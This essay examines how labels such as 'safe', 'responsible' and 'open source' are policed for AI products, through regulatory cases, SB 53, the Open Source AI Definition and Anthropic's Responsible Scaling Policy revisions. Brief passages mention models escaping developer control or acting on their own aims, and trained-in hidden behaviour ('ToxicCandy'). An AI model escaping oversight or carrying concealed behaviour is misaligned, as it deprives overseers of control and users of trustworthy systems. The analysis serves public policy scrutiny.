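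Whether "safe" is puffery or a factual claim can depend on context. In 2015 a federal judge in California allowed taxi companies to sue Uber over advertising that included the phrase "safest rides on the road". Passengers could take it to mean that Uber's rides were measurably safer than taxis, particularly since Uber compared its background checks with theirs. Similarly, "our model is safe" might be puffery on its own but could be a factual claim next to a table of test results.

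When a developer says its model passed a named test, a competitor can challenge the claim by showing that the model did not pass, or that the test was too poor to support the conclusion the developer drew from it.

This rule gives companies a reason to be vague. A developer that publishes a failure rate can face a lawsuit if the rate is wrong, while one that calls its model "responsible" and publishes nothing faces little legal risk. Courts still have good reasons for the rule, since judges would otherwise have to decide what responsibility requires just to settle an advertising dispute. But lawsuits therefore cannot stop companies from misusing the vaguest labels. A hospital can avoid the problem by refusing to buy until the supplier puts a number in the contract.

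### The first cases on AI claims

Regulators can act before a competitor loses money. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, also requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. It can therefore win a case by showing that a company had no reasonable basis for its claim, even if nobody knows whether the claim is true.

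In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, announced its first penalties for false claims about using AI. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000. In September the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. The table shows some of the cases from 2024 and 2025.

| Authority and year | Company | Claim | What the authority alleged or found | Result |
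|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, 2024 | Delphia | AI used clients' data to choose investments | The company did not have this capability | $225,000 penalty |
| FTC, 2024 | DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | The company had not tested whether it performed as well as a lawyer | $193,000 payment |
| Texas, 2024 | Pieces Technologies | Fewer than one severe error per 100,000 | The figure was probably inaccurate | Duty to explain its figures; no fine |
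| FTC, 2024 | IntelliVision | Its face recognition had no racial or gender bias | The company lacked evidence | Ban on unsupported claims |
| FTC, 2025 | Workado | It detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy | A test on general text found 53% | Ban on unsupported claims |

Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000 (a hallucination is a statement the software has made up). The Texas attorney general called the figure deceptive. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed that if it advertises such figures, it will either explain what they mean and how it calculates them, or have an independent auditor confirm them.

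To support a rate below one in 100,000 with the same confidence as in the earlier chatbot example, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors, using a set rule for which errors count as severe. If Pieces had called its software "responsible", Texas would have had no figure to question. The settlement makes the number more useful to hospitals, which is probably better than a fine that scared other companies out of publishing numbers.

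Workado's case shows how a figure can be misleading outside its context. According to the FTC, the company trained its detector mostly on academic writing but advertised it for everything from blog posts to Wikipedia entries. The detector was 53% accurate, little better than chance.

Most of the other cases concern money or whether a company used AI at all. *AI Washing* (Fernandes, Glonina and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the International Trademark Association, describes two cases from 2025. The SEC accused Alberto Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of telling investors that AI completed users' purchases when contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere entered them by hand. The FTC accused Air AI, which sold automated telephone agents, of making unsupported promises about how much its customers would earn.

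Fernandes and colleagues found no landmark court decision on exaggerated claims about AI in any of the countries they examined, but concluded that existing law was generally adequate and that no gap required new legislation. Their conclusion is convincing for cases like Nate's, where investigators could find out who had entered the orders, but less so for "safe" or "aligned", because a regulator cannot show that a claim is false if nobody has agreed what would make it true.

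The FTC has also withdrawn from part of this work. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, one of the five companies in Operation AI Comply, saying the order unduly burdened AI innovation. But Rytr's case was unusual because the FTC had accused the company of supplying a tool that could write fake reviews, not of lying about what the tool did.

### Claims that a product is safe

The FTC's closest case to one about a safety label was against Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-based weapon scanners to schools. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated how well its scanners could detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. At one school, a student had carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another student. The settlement required Evolv to let some schools cancel their contracts. This helped those schools more than a payment to the government would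 have, because they could stop paying for the scanners if they no longer trusted them.

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled buyers by calling its driver-assistance system "Autopilot", since the driver has to watch the road the whole time. The department threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days unless the company corrected its marketing. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing. The case had begun in 2022, so buyers saw the name for more than three years before it was resolved. But the threatened penalty was proportionate to Tesla's gain, because a month without sales in California would have cost the company far more than the fines in most AI cases.

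Misleading safety claims about chatbots are harder to act against. In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies, whose chatbots play fictional characters, accusing it among other things of misleading the public about how safe they were for children. The state has to show that particular statements gave parents a false impression. It can do this without a general definition of a safe chatbot, because a court can compare the statements with what the company knew about conversations on self-harm.

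All three cases concern people whom a product has hurt or could easily hurt. They help little with claims that a model would not resist its operators or help cause a disaster, because by the time there are victims, it is too late to correct the label.

### False statements about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers some claims of that kind. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk.

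The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A developer that falsely called its model free of racial bias would not break this rule, though it might break consumer law.

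The Act adds a second ban for large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they may not make false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. This ban is easier to enforce than the first because an investigator can compare the company's conduct with its framework.

Neither ban applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The developer has to meet both conditions, so sincere belief is not enough. Suppose a company says its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. The exception would probably protect the company if it had run the best available tests and they missed something, but probably not if its own staff had warned that the tests were broken.

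Without such an exception, developers would have good reason to say as little as possible about risks that nobody knows how to measure. But experts disagree about what tests of a model's aims can prove, so a developer can find respectable support for many different conclusions. A company could call its model aligned on fairly thin evidence and still argue, under the exception, that this was reasonable at the time.

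The Act's penalties apply only to large developers and are small for companies of that size. Only the state's attorney general can seek them, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. By the rule given earlier, if the chance of being caught is 10%, a $1 million penalty deters only false statements worth less than $100,000 to the company. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $100,000 in less than two hours. Damage to its reputation could be a stronger deterrent, and the Act also protects employees who report serious dangers, which raises the chance of being caught.

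The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made an early attempt to use the Act. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the Midas Project argued that the framework required models with that rating to have safeguards against acting on aims of their own. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been unclear on this point.

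If the wording was unclear, OpenAI could claim its reading was reasonable. A company that writes its own standard can therefore gain from writing it unclearly, if a court accepts the ambiguity as an excuse. The accusation did at least make OpenAI state its interpretation publicly, so critics can now hold the company to it.

### 37signals and the history of a phrase

Most arguments about "open source" never reach a court or regulator. In December 2025 the software company 37signals released Fizzy, a task-tracking tool, and called it open source. Anyone may read, change and run the code, but the licence forbids offering it as a competing hosted service. That breaks the Open Source Definition, which does not allow a licence to exclude a field of business.

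David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals knew about the definition but rejected its authority. He argued that the OSI had failed to get a trademark because "open source" was "already in wide circulation", with a meaning people could work out from the words themselves.

Whitacre (2025), in *OSI Really Did Initiate Open Source*, searched about 53 million posts from 1986 to 2013 in the computing sections of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Before the Open Source Initiative (OSI) was founded, 0.004% of posts mentioned "open source". Afterwards 0.686% did, more than 150 times the earlier share. Books and three computer magazines followed a similar pattern. Frank Hecker's internal paper at Netscape used the phrase once in November 1997, and the version he prepared for the public in May 1998 used it 305 times.

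Whitacre worked for the software company Sentry and helped to launch Fair Source, a separate name for restricted licences like 37signals', so he would gain if companies stopped calling such licences open source. But his counts are easy to check, and they agree with the written record. People did use the phrase "open source" before 1998, as Caldera had in 1996, but it was not widely used. Hansson was also wrong about why the trademark failed, since a phrase can be too descriptive to register even if nobody has used it before.

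The second part of Hansson's argument, that people take the meaning from the words themselves, is stronger, and Stallman made nearly the same point in the 1990s. Whitacre's counts show who made the phrase popular but not how buyers understand it now, which matters more than either side's account of its history. If most buyers expect to be allowed to build a business on open source code, Fizzy's label misleads them, whatever the phrase meant in 1996. Nobody in this quarrel produced a survey of what buyers expect.

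Whitacre invited 37signals to adopt the name Fair Source by proposing a change to its code on GitHub, a site where programmers work together. Hansson closed the proposal but kept discussing it there. On 19 December Whitacre still described Fizzy as a product that 37signals chose to call open source "in open defiance" of the OSI. He thought such disputes should proceed this way, because nobody owns the phrase and people have to win the argument by persuasion. He agreed with Mitchell that harassment and bare claims of authority have no place in it.

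### When public correction works

Other companies have changed their wording after objections. In 2018 Redis Labs, another database company, added the Commons Clause to the licence for some of its add-on programs and called the result a modified Apache licence. Developers objected that this made a restricted licence sound like a well-known open source one. In early 2019 the company replaced it with a licence that had "Source Available" in its name, saying that the old combination had confused people. Sentry called its program Codecov open source in 2023, although the licence was restricted, and stopped doing so after similar objections.

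In both cases the critics got the name changed but not the restriction. This still protected the label, because buyers could see from the new name that they were getting something else. A company can easily change a word if another respectable one is available, but giving up a restriction may mean giving up income.

Elastic, which makes a widely used search program, also changed its terms. In January 2021 it announced, under the slogan "Doubling down on open", a move to licences that restrict competing services. Within days the OSI said that one of them was not an open source licence. In 2024 Elastic added the AGPL as an option and celebrated that its program was open source again. The celebration suggests that the label still had value, but Elastic said it acted then because Amazon had built its own version under a different name, which left Elastic with less to fear from it.

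Public correction has failed when a company denied that the critics' standard applied to it. Hansson did so openly, and Meta continued to call its Llama models open source despite the OSI's objections. Both could also reach a large audience without their critics' help. Redis Labs and Sentry, by contrast, sell tools to programmers, so their critics included customers. These well-known disputes are a biased sample, though, because a company that checks the definition and chooses another word before its announcement never needs public correction.

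Critics who dispute that an AI system is "safe" have no written definition to cite, so they tend to compare the company's conduct with what the industry normally does. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 without publishing a report on its safety tests, as other leading developers usually did. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and a researcher at Anthropic also criticised it. Both worked for competitors, but anyone could confirm that the report was missing. xAI published one in August, which it may have planned to do anyway. Publishing a report did not show that Grok 4 was safe, since such reports can contain bad results, but it gave outsiders specific claims to question.

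## Changing what a label requires: the open source AI definition and responsible scaling policies

Redis Labs and Sentry gave way to critics who could cite a written standard that had hardly changed in twenty years. That standard was hard to apply to AI, so the Open Source Initiative (OSI) wrote a separate definition in 2024. Between 2023 and 2026, the AI developer Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle increasingly dangerous models. Both organisations changed what a favourable label required while others were already relying on that label.

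### Which part of a model is the source?

The Open Source Definition's second criterion requires source code in the form that a programmer would prefer to modify. For a program, that form is easy to identify, because a programmer who wants to fix a bug edits the source code, which a compiler then turns into something the computer can run.

A model's weights come from training rather than being written by hand, and the preferred form for modifying it depends on the change. Most people who want to change a finished model train it further on new examples, which requires the weights but none of the original data. Someone who wants to remove the influence of certain documents may have to change the data and retrain the model.

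If a model's weights count as its source, the old definition makes every model whose weights come under an approved licence open source, but if the training data count instead, hardly any well-known model qualifies. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* rejects the comparison between training data and source code, because people write programs line by line, while a model acquires its abilities in training that even its developers struggle to repeat. The OSI decided that the preferred form for modifying a model was a combination of things.

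### What the definition requires

The OSI published version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) on 28 October 2024. It keeps the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, and lists what a developer must provide so that people can exercise them.

| Component | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| Code | The complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the system, under an OSI-approved licence |
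| Parameters | The weights and configuration settings, under OSI-approved terms |
| Data information | Enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system |

In its definition of open source AI, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) used the word "terms" instead of "licence" for the weights because nobody yet knows whether copyright covers them, and so whether a licence is the right legal tool. The OSI never required open source programs to come with a compiler, but it does require AI systems to come with their training code, because training code isn't standardised the way compilers are.

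Under the data information requirement, quoted in JD Supra's *Opening up about AI*, the developer must describe all the training data, list the publicly available data and where to get them, and do the same for data obtainable from third parties. The OSI wanted to allow for data that a developer may use but not share. For example, a hospital may train a model on patients' records but can't publish them. It can describe the records precisely enough for another hospital to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

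Copyright causes a similar problem because European law lets developers train on some copyrighted text without letting them redistribute it, as All Things Open points out. A large collection of web pages will also contain some protected material by accident, and the OSI did not want a model to lose its label because someone found one protected work in its training data.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has given inconsistent accounts of when developers must share data. Its FAQ requires them to share any data that others may freely copy and reshare. The OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) accepts detailed information in place of the data only when the data can't be distributed. In September 2026 the OSI wrote, without that condition, that developers release either the data or a detailed account of how they built the dataset. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence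 Definition 1.0* (2025) reads the definition itself as requiring only the information.

If a developer could lawfully publish its training data but withholds them to keep them from competitors, its system fails the open source AI definition under the OSI's answers but passes under the summary of September 2026. Reporters have made the opposite mistake of overstating the requirement. For example, Gizmodo's *What Does Open-Source AI Actually Mean?* said that the training data themselves must be freely available.

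### Choosing the models that should pass

The OSI had first planned to finish its definition in 2025. The organisations it consulted feared that "open source AI" would lose its meaning by then, or that European regulators would define it first, so the board set a deadline of October 2024. Early that year, the OSI's director, Stefano Maffulli, warned in *Moving a step closer to defining Open Source AI* that if the OSI didn't keep up, "we'll be irrelevant".

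In February 2024 four groups of volunteers each studied one system and voted on which components people needed to use, study, modify and share it. Training code and weights were rated "required" and training datasets "maybe required". The Open Source Initiative chose to require only components rated above "maybe required", which left out training datasets, and it admits that this cutoff was arbitrary. It wanted to see whether a definition without the data would cover models that were clearly not open source, such as Meta's Llama.

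The wording on data became stricter during drafting. The March 2024 draft asked for details of the datasets and how the developer had obtained and cleaned them. In *The data requirement*, a participant in the Open Source Initiative (OSI) online forum called this "really just a transparency requirement" borrowed from EU law, and proposed demanding enough detail to replicate the entire dataset. The OSI didn't go that far, but a later draft, quoted in its *Explaining the concept of Data information*, required enough detail for a skilled person to recreate an equivalent system "using the same or similar data".

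Volunteers then compared the drafts with 13 systems whose makers called them open. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM and two others would probably have passed under different licences. Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed.

The OSI came close to writing its definition to fit products chosen in advance. Its board insisted that the definition have existing examples, and the volunteers tested whether a definition that didn't require the data would include Pythia and exclude Llama. Two of the eight people in the group that studied Llama 2 worked for Meta, and a Microsoft employee was in the Pythia group. But Meta's and Microsoft's models failed to meet the definition, and most of those that passed came from non-profit and research groups, so the companies gained little if they were trying to capture the definition.

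A bigger weakness is that outsiders have trouble applying the definition. Most of the volunteers couldn't finish their reviews because they couldn't find the documents they needed. The OSI therefore decided to keep approving only legal terms, not individual AI systems. It takes expert judgement, not just a reading of the licence, to tell whether a description of data would let a skilled person build an equivalent model. The only complete test is to retrain the model, which can cost millions of dollars for a large one.

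### "No data, no freedom"

A Debian developer set out the main objection shortly before the definition appeared, in *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2*. Anyone can remove advertisements from an open source program by deleting the code responsible. But if a model starts inserting advertisements into its answers, the developer argued, only the company that holds the training data can find the cause and produce a clean version. The developer used the unofficial name "ToxicCandy" for models released under an open source licence with their training data hidden.

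This is slightly overstated, since users can often suppress unwanted behaviour by training a model further. But they would have trouble proving that the behaviour was gone for good, which matters if somebody put it there on purpose. The developer asked whether Debian should vote on its own rule for AI models. A proposal for such a vote followed in 2025, but its author withdrew it when others wanted more time to think.

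Writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, Kühn (2024) objected in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* that the public cannot reproduce a system from a description of its data. He blamed the OSI's decision that a definition would be pointless if no existing system could meet it. He thought this gave too much influence to people who would profit if their systems qualified. He also thought the OSI had hurried, because it had only a handful of large language models to study, whereas programmers had shared free software for many years before anybody wrote the Open Source Definition. Kühn did not claim to know the right rule, and guessed that finding one would take at least a decade. Until then, he wanted the OSI to call its text "recommendations".

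His most important argument was that once companies rely on a definition, its steward will find it nearly impossible to tell them that their systems no longer qualify. A standard is easier to loosen than to tighten, because tightening it takes the label from somebody who may have built a business on it. A steward that is unsure should therefore start with the stricter rule, or use a provisional name, as Kühn proposed.

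Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, thinks AI did not need a separate one. A year after the AI definition was released, he told FOSS Force that the OSI had hoped to reduce open-washing, but that open-washing was still the problem. He said most AI companies had not accepted the OSI's authority. He also argued that a model which remembers conversations turns its users into contributors, who would have to make their chats public. That argument is weak, because open source licences have never required people to publish what they do with a program in private.

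Brock would define openness separately for code, data and weights, which raise different legal questions. She had seen a report sponsored by Meta that made up its own definition of open source AI, and thought this would not have happened if the OSI had left the subject alone. But Meta was calling Llama open source more than a year before the OSI had a definition.

The OSI replied that requiring all the data would limit open source AI to models trained only on open data, which it said would be a "tiny" niche. This is convincing for medicine, since no hospital could meet the stricter rule without exposing its patients. The argument is weaker for general language models, because by September 2025 the OSI itself reported that more open training datasets were being released and described OLMo as trained entirely on such data. The niche under the OSI's own rule is also small, since Mozilla found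 that none of sixteen notable open releases gave the required account of their data.

### Llama

The best-known dispute over the label is about licence terms, not data. Meta lets people download its Llama models and calls them open source. But the Llama licence requires a company to get separate permission from Meta if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. An acceptable use policy also forbids certain harmful or illegal uses. Early versions of the licence barred developers from using Llama's output to improve other language models, while later ones allow it if the new model's name begins with "Llama".

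The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* judged the Llama 3 licences by the old definition alone. They fail freedom 0, because users may not run the models for every purpose, and they break the criteria that forbid discrimination against people or fields of use. The OSI added that newer licences exclude "any persons in the European Union". That overstates the restriction, which covers only models that handle images as well as text and doesn't apply to people who only use a product built on them. The verdict holds without this restriction, because the limit on large companies and the list of forbidden uses are enough to fail the definition.

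Meta answered that "There is no single open source AI definition", according to *The Future of Open Source AI*, a Joomla Community Magazine article about an OSI meeting in February 2025. Meta has also said that older definitions don't capture the complexity of AI models. This would be a fair reply to criticism of Llama for withholding its training data, because people disagree honestly about data. It doesn't answer the complaint about the licence, because a rule that excludes some companies and some uses has the same effect on a model as on a program.

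Critics of the OSAID nevertheless feared that it had helped Meta by suggesting that "open source" means something different for AI. The OSI replied that Meta's misuse of the term came first. Both can be right, since Meta didn't need the new definition to misuse the term, but a second official definition makes it easier to present the meaning of "open source" as unsettled.

### What the label is worth in Europe

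The EU's AI Act gave developers a legal reason to want the "open source" label. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must write technical documentation for regulators and supply information to businesses that build on the model. The Act exempts a model from both duties if it has a free and open source licence and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Developers of exempt models who are based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. All developers of exempt models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

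The open source label helps makers of smaller models most, because the Act's exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, so Meta would have had to provide the documentation under any licence.

At the February 2025 meeting Jordan Maris, who follows EU policy for the OSI, complained that the exemption had no precise definition. He said that policymakers in Brussels knew of only two visions of open source AI, Meta's and the OSI's, and that the OSI faced 41 lobbyists with a budget of €9 million. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how it would interpret the Act. Under these guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it limits a model to research or non-commercial use, or if it requires separate permission once a product has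 a certain number of users. The licences for Llama and MiniMax's M2.7 both fail that test.

The Commission accepted the OSI's principle about licences, on which programmers had agreed for decades, but not its new rule on data, on which they were still divided. A developer that releases its model's weights under the Apache licence but keeps its training code secret can qualify for the exemption, although the model fails the OSI's definition. The OSI had hurried partly to prevent regulators from writing their own definition, but the Commission wrote one for the exemption.

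### Revision by invitation

The OSI called version 1.0 a conversation starter. In February 2025, it planned to collect problems that year, work through the main ones in 2026, and update the definition by the last quarter of 2026.

The discussions in autumn 2026 were small. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) lists meetings in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 21 October and in Barcelona on 27 October, to gather views on the definition's future. They followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The Initiative's invitation to the Raleigh meeting, *Open Source AI Salon*, asked guests not to share the registration link, to keep the discussion within "a small group of experts".

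The OSI also had a new executive director, Duane O'Brien, and its stated aims for the Raleigh meeting fell well short of rewriting the definition. The Open Source Initiative's *OSI brings the State of the Source to All Things Open 2026* (2026) mentions seeding a research agenda and advancing the definition's "practical implementation". When the Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026) appeared on 1 December, with a month of the promised quarter left, the website still listed version 1.0.

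The delay is understandable, because the hardest question hasn't become easier. *What the OSS Summit Says About OSS in 2026* (2026), by RedMonk, a firm that studies software developers, reported in May that people in the field disagreed about licences for data and about who should settle the matter. It also found that many younger developers regard a strict defence of the term "open source" as quaint or pedantic. If that view is typical, the OSI could lose its influence over the term faster through developers' indifference than through any mistake in the definition's text.

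### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Scaling means training more capable models, mainly by using more computing power. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the American safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at the time in ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with what people could do without a language model, or if it showed early signs of being able to act on its own. Each level had its own rules for protecting the model's weights from theft and for releasing the model.

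Anthropic's central commitment was that if it became able to build models whose safety rules it couldn't yet meet, it would pause training or delay release until it could meet them. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, so that it would not be writing the rules for a model it already had.

Anthropic could imagine loosening the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

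### Three years of rewriting

Anthropic replaced its responsible scaling policy with a second version in October 2024. The new version named specific dangerous abilities, such as helping someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and stated which safeguards each would trigger. Anthropic said a year's experience had shown that some of the old rules were too rigid, and it reported small breaches of them, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. SaferAI, a French organisation that rates such policies, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 because the new version replaced some measurable thresholds with descriptions.

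The second version also widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer, not only a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. The reasoning was that Anthropic's own model would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act.

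In May 2025 Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established this. The policy therefore affected the company's decisions. Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had amended the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, objected that this left out employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Even if the narrower standard is reasonable, making the change a week before the company had to meet the standard invites the suspicion that it would otherwise have failed.

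The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up the general promise to pause. Under the new text, it will delay development if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding. Every three to six months, it must publish a report on the risks of its models, which outside experts review in some circumstances.

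| Subject | First version (2023) | Later text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards lag behind capability | Pause training or delay release | Delay if Anthropic leads the field and the risk is significant (2026) | Weakened |
| The next safety level | Define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | No such deadline (2024) | Weakened |
| Longest gap between tests | Three months | Six months (2024) | Weakened |
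| What triggers stronger safeguards | Short descriptions of each level | Named abilities, each with required safeguards (2024) | Clarified, with fewer numbers |
| Public reporting | Share test results where possible | Regular risk reports, some with outside review (2026) | Strengthened |

### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the world may become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic also said that tests of dangerous abilities often give ambiguous results, and that a single company can't reach the highest levels of security without help from governments, which had been slow to act.

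Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, welcomed the new reports. But he took the change as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, which weakens the argument from competition. A promise to pause is valuable mainly because it still applies when pausing is hard, and it loses that value if the company may drop it once rivals are close behind. In Anthropic's defence, it had hoped in 2023 that other companies and governments would adopt similar limits, and they mostly had not. A company should be able to change a plan that has failed, and openly withdrawing a promise it no longer intends to keep is better than leaving it published.

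The risk reports help outsiders, who can check the reasoning in them and see how far Anthropic's safeguards have fallen behind. But in most cases Anthropic decides afterwards what to do about the shortfall, whereas in the 2023 policy it said in advance what it would do.

### A name that praises itself

METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy and promoted the term for any developer's policy of this kind. Within weeks, Siméon Campos, who heads SaferAI, objected in an October 2023 essay. He argued that the framework left out basic steps of risk management, such as stating how much risk is acceptable, and that its name misled people about how much the framework delivered. He suggested a plainer name, such as "voluntary safety commitments".

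The name "responsible scaling policy" assumes that scaling under the policy is responsible, which is what its readers need to judge. People who believe that nobody should build more powerful models think no scaling is responsible, but they have to call it responsible to refer to the document by name. If it had been called "voluntary safety commitments", readers would have known that nobody could force the company to comply.

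Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended such policies that same month as "pauses done right". He argued that a call for an immediate halt left open when it should end, whereas these policies specified in advance what would start and end a pause. That was a good reason to call Anthropic's policy responsible in 2023, but it became much weaker in 2026, when Anthropic made the pause depend on its lead over competitors and kept the policy's name. Anthropic could reply that continuing is the responsible choice when others won't stop. That position is defensible, but "responsible" would then describe nearly the opposite conduct.

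Other developers mostly chose names that describe the policy's subject. OpenAI published a Preparedness Framework in December 2023, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and Meta a Frontier AI Framework in 2025. METR itself later called the whole group "frontier safety policies". The words "safety" and "preparedness" are still slightly flattering, but people can call a safety framework bad without contradiction, whereas calling a responsible scaling policy irresponsible sounds contradictory.

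OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a plainer name than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but that doesn't make its requirements stronger. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust them if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, much as Anthropic had done six months earlier.

### Who could object, and to which text

People outside the Open Source Initiative (OSI) could object to its definition before it took effect. Anyone could read the drafting forum, and people who wanted to post could join for free, according to the OSI's *A public forum to discuss the Open Source AI Definition*. Volunteers put their initials beside their votes on a public spreadsheet. After somebody noticed in September 2024 that only the Llama 2 group had been able to cast negative votes, the OSI removed those votes and got the same result when it recounted.

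The openness had limits. The OSI concedes that the pace sometimes hindered agreement, and some companies complained that they had no time to form an official position. Kühn stood for the OSI's board in 2025, promising to have the definition repealed. The OSI did not count votes for him or Richard Fontana, who ran with him, because they had not signed its board agreement in the required form. In 2026, the OSI moved from a forum anyone could read to invitation-only meetings.

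Anthropic's board approves changes to its responsible scaling policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members elect some of the directors but have no financial interest in the company. Outsiders could criticise a new version once it was published but, as is normal for a company's own policy, had no formal part in writing it. So people who had relied on the promise to pause, such as employees who joined because of it, had no vote on removing it unless they sat on the board or the trust.

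The OSI keeps the drafts of its definition on its website, and Anthropic publishes old versions of its policy with a summary of the changes, so critics have been able to compare the texts line by line. California's SB 53 has made part of this compulsory for large developers. A developer that materially changes its published safety framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, but the law doesn't prevent it from weakening the framework.

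The OSI created a separate label, "open source AI", and left the Open Source Definition unchanged, so a program that was open source in 2023 still qualifies under the same criteria. Anthropic changed the contents of its Responsible Scaling Policy but kept the title, so only the version number distinguishes the new policy from the old. A customer whose 2023 contract obliged Anthropic to follow "its Responsible Scaling Policy", without naming a version, could have found in 2026 that the contract no longer included the promise to pause.

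## Replacing a worn-out word

Anthropic kept the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" after dropping the promise that best justified it. Other organisations have instead renamed something that stayed much the same. Some gave up a word because critics had caught them misusing it, and others because so many people had adopted it that listeners no longer understood it. A new word can be more exact, but at first it lacks the goodwill that made the old one valuable.

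### Honest names for restricted licences

Source-available software comes with code that anyone may read, but its licence forbids something the Open Source Definition allows. Redis Labs put the term in the name of its licence in 2019, after developers objected to its earlier wording. HashiCorp used the term from the start when it moved Terraform, a popular program for setting up servers, to a restricted licence in August 2023. Many users were still angry, because they understood the new licence and did not want it. Within weeks, some of them had copied the last open source version and begun developing it separately as OpenTofu.

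Sellers have little reason to stretch the meaning of "source-available", because the term does little to make a product sound better. But it is very broad, and can cover both a licence that only lets customers look at the code and one that allows everything except selling a competing service.

Sentry and several smaller companies launched Fair Source in 2024 as a narrower name for the more generous licences. Whitacre (2025), in *Something Big Happened in 1998*, describes it as a niche for the best licences that bar competitors but eventually become open source. Anyone must be able to read the code, and users may run, change and share it with only minimal restrictions to protect the producer's business. The producer must also release each version as open source after a delay, which is two years under Sentry's own licence.

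Some products fail this definition because of the delay rule. The licence for 37signals' Fizzy sets no date for opening the code, so the company would have had to promise one to use the name Whitacre offered. It kept "open source" instead. Fair Source has attracted young companies such as Keygen and GitButler, which had less of a reputation to rely on. The name could still lose its meaning, since "fair" is a compliment and people can argue about which restrictions are "minimal".

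### "Open weights"

Developers of AI models can use "open weights" to say that they have released the weights without implying that they have released the training data. The US Department of Commerce used an even more literal phrase in the title of a July 2024 report on such models, "Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights". Developers have been less consistent in their wording. The table gives the terms they used for six well-known releases, none of which included the full training data.

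| Release | Developer's term | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma (Google, 2024) | Open model | Google's own, with a list of forbidden uses |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | Open source | Meta's own, with limits on very large companies and on uses |
| R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) | Open source | MIT |
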